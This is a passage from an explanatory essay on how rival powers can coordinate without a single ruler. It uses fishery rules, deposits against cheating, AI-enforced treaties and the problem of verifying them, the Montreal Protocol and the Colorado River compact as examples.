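Many independent powers can avoid uncontrolled competition without a single ruler by agreeing on limits and keeping to them. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day, every fisher moved one spot along, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers watched for cheating and enforced the rules themselves.

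Influence is spread out in such a system. If one fisher had wanted a longer season, the others might have adjusted the rules slightly, but he couldn't have imposed his own.

To reach an agreement, the parties need to know roughly how strong each of them is. Otherwise, both may choose to fight, as B and C chose a duel that each expected to win. Countries can't always prove their strength safely, because revealing where they keep their missiles could help an enemy destroy the missiles. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let countries prove the relevant facts without revealing anything else.

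The parties also need a reason to keep their promises, because a side that grows stronger after a deal may demand more, as A did after building its road. One remedy is for two countries to each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they are caught cheating. If cheating would gain a country the equivalent of 10 fields and the others would detect it half the time, the deposit has to be worth more than 20 fields. Neither country can be able to seize the deposit, so this remedy won't work once one of them is dominant.

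AGI might enforce treaties. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this. Such inspection could be very difficult. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for checking whether an object was really a nuclear weapon, with a hidden flaw that would let a country cheat. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object that contained very little nuclear material. Modern AI systems are much harder to inspect than a short program, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

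The agreement has to cover enough of the parties who could undermine it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. This gave countries a reason to sign the treaty and made it harder for manufacturers to move production to countries outside it.

Finally, the parties need a way to change the rules without letting one of them rewrite everything. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its timetables by a two-thirds vote, and they did so several times as scientists learned more about the damage. The seven Colorado River states adopted a much stricter rule in 1922, requiring all seven to consent before their agreement could end.
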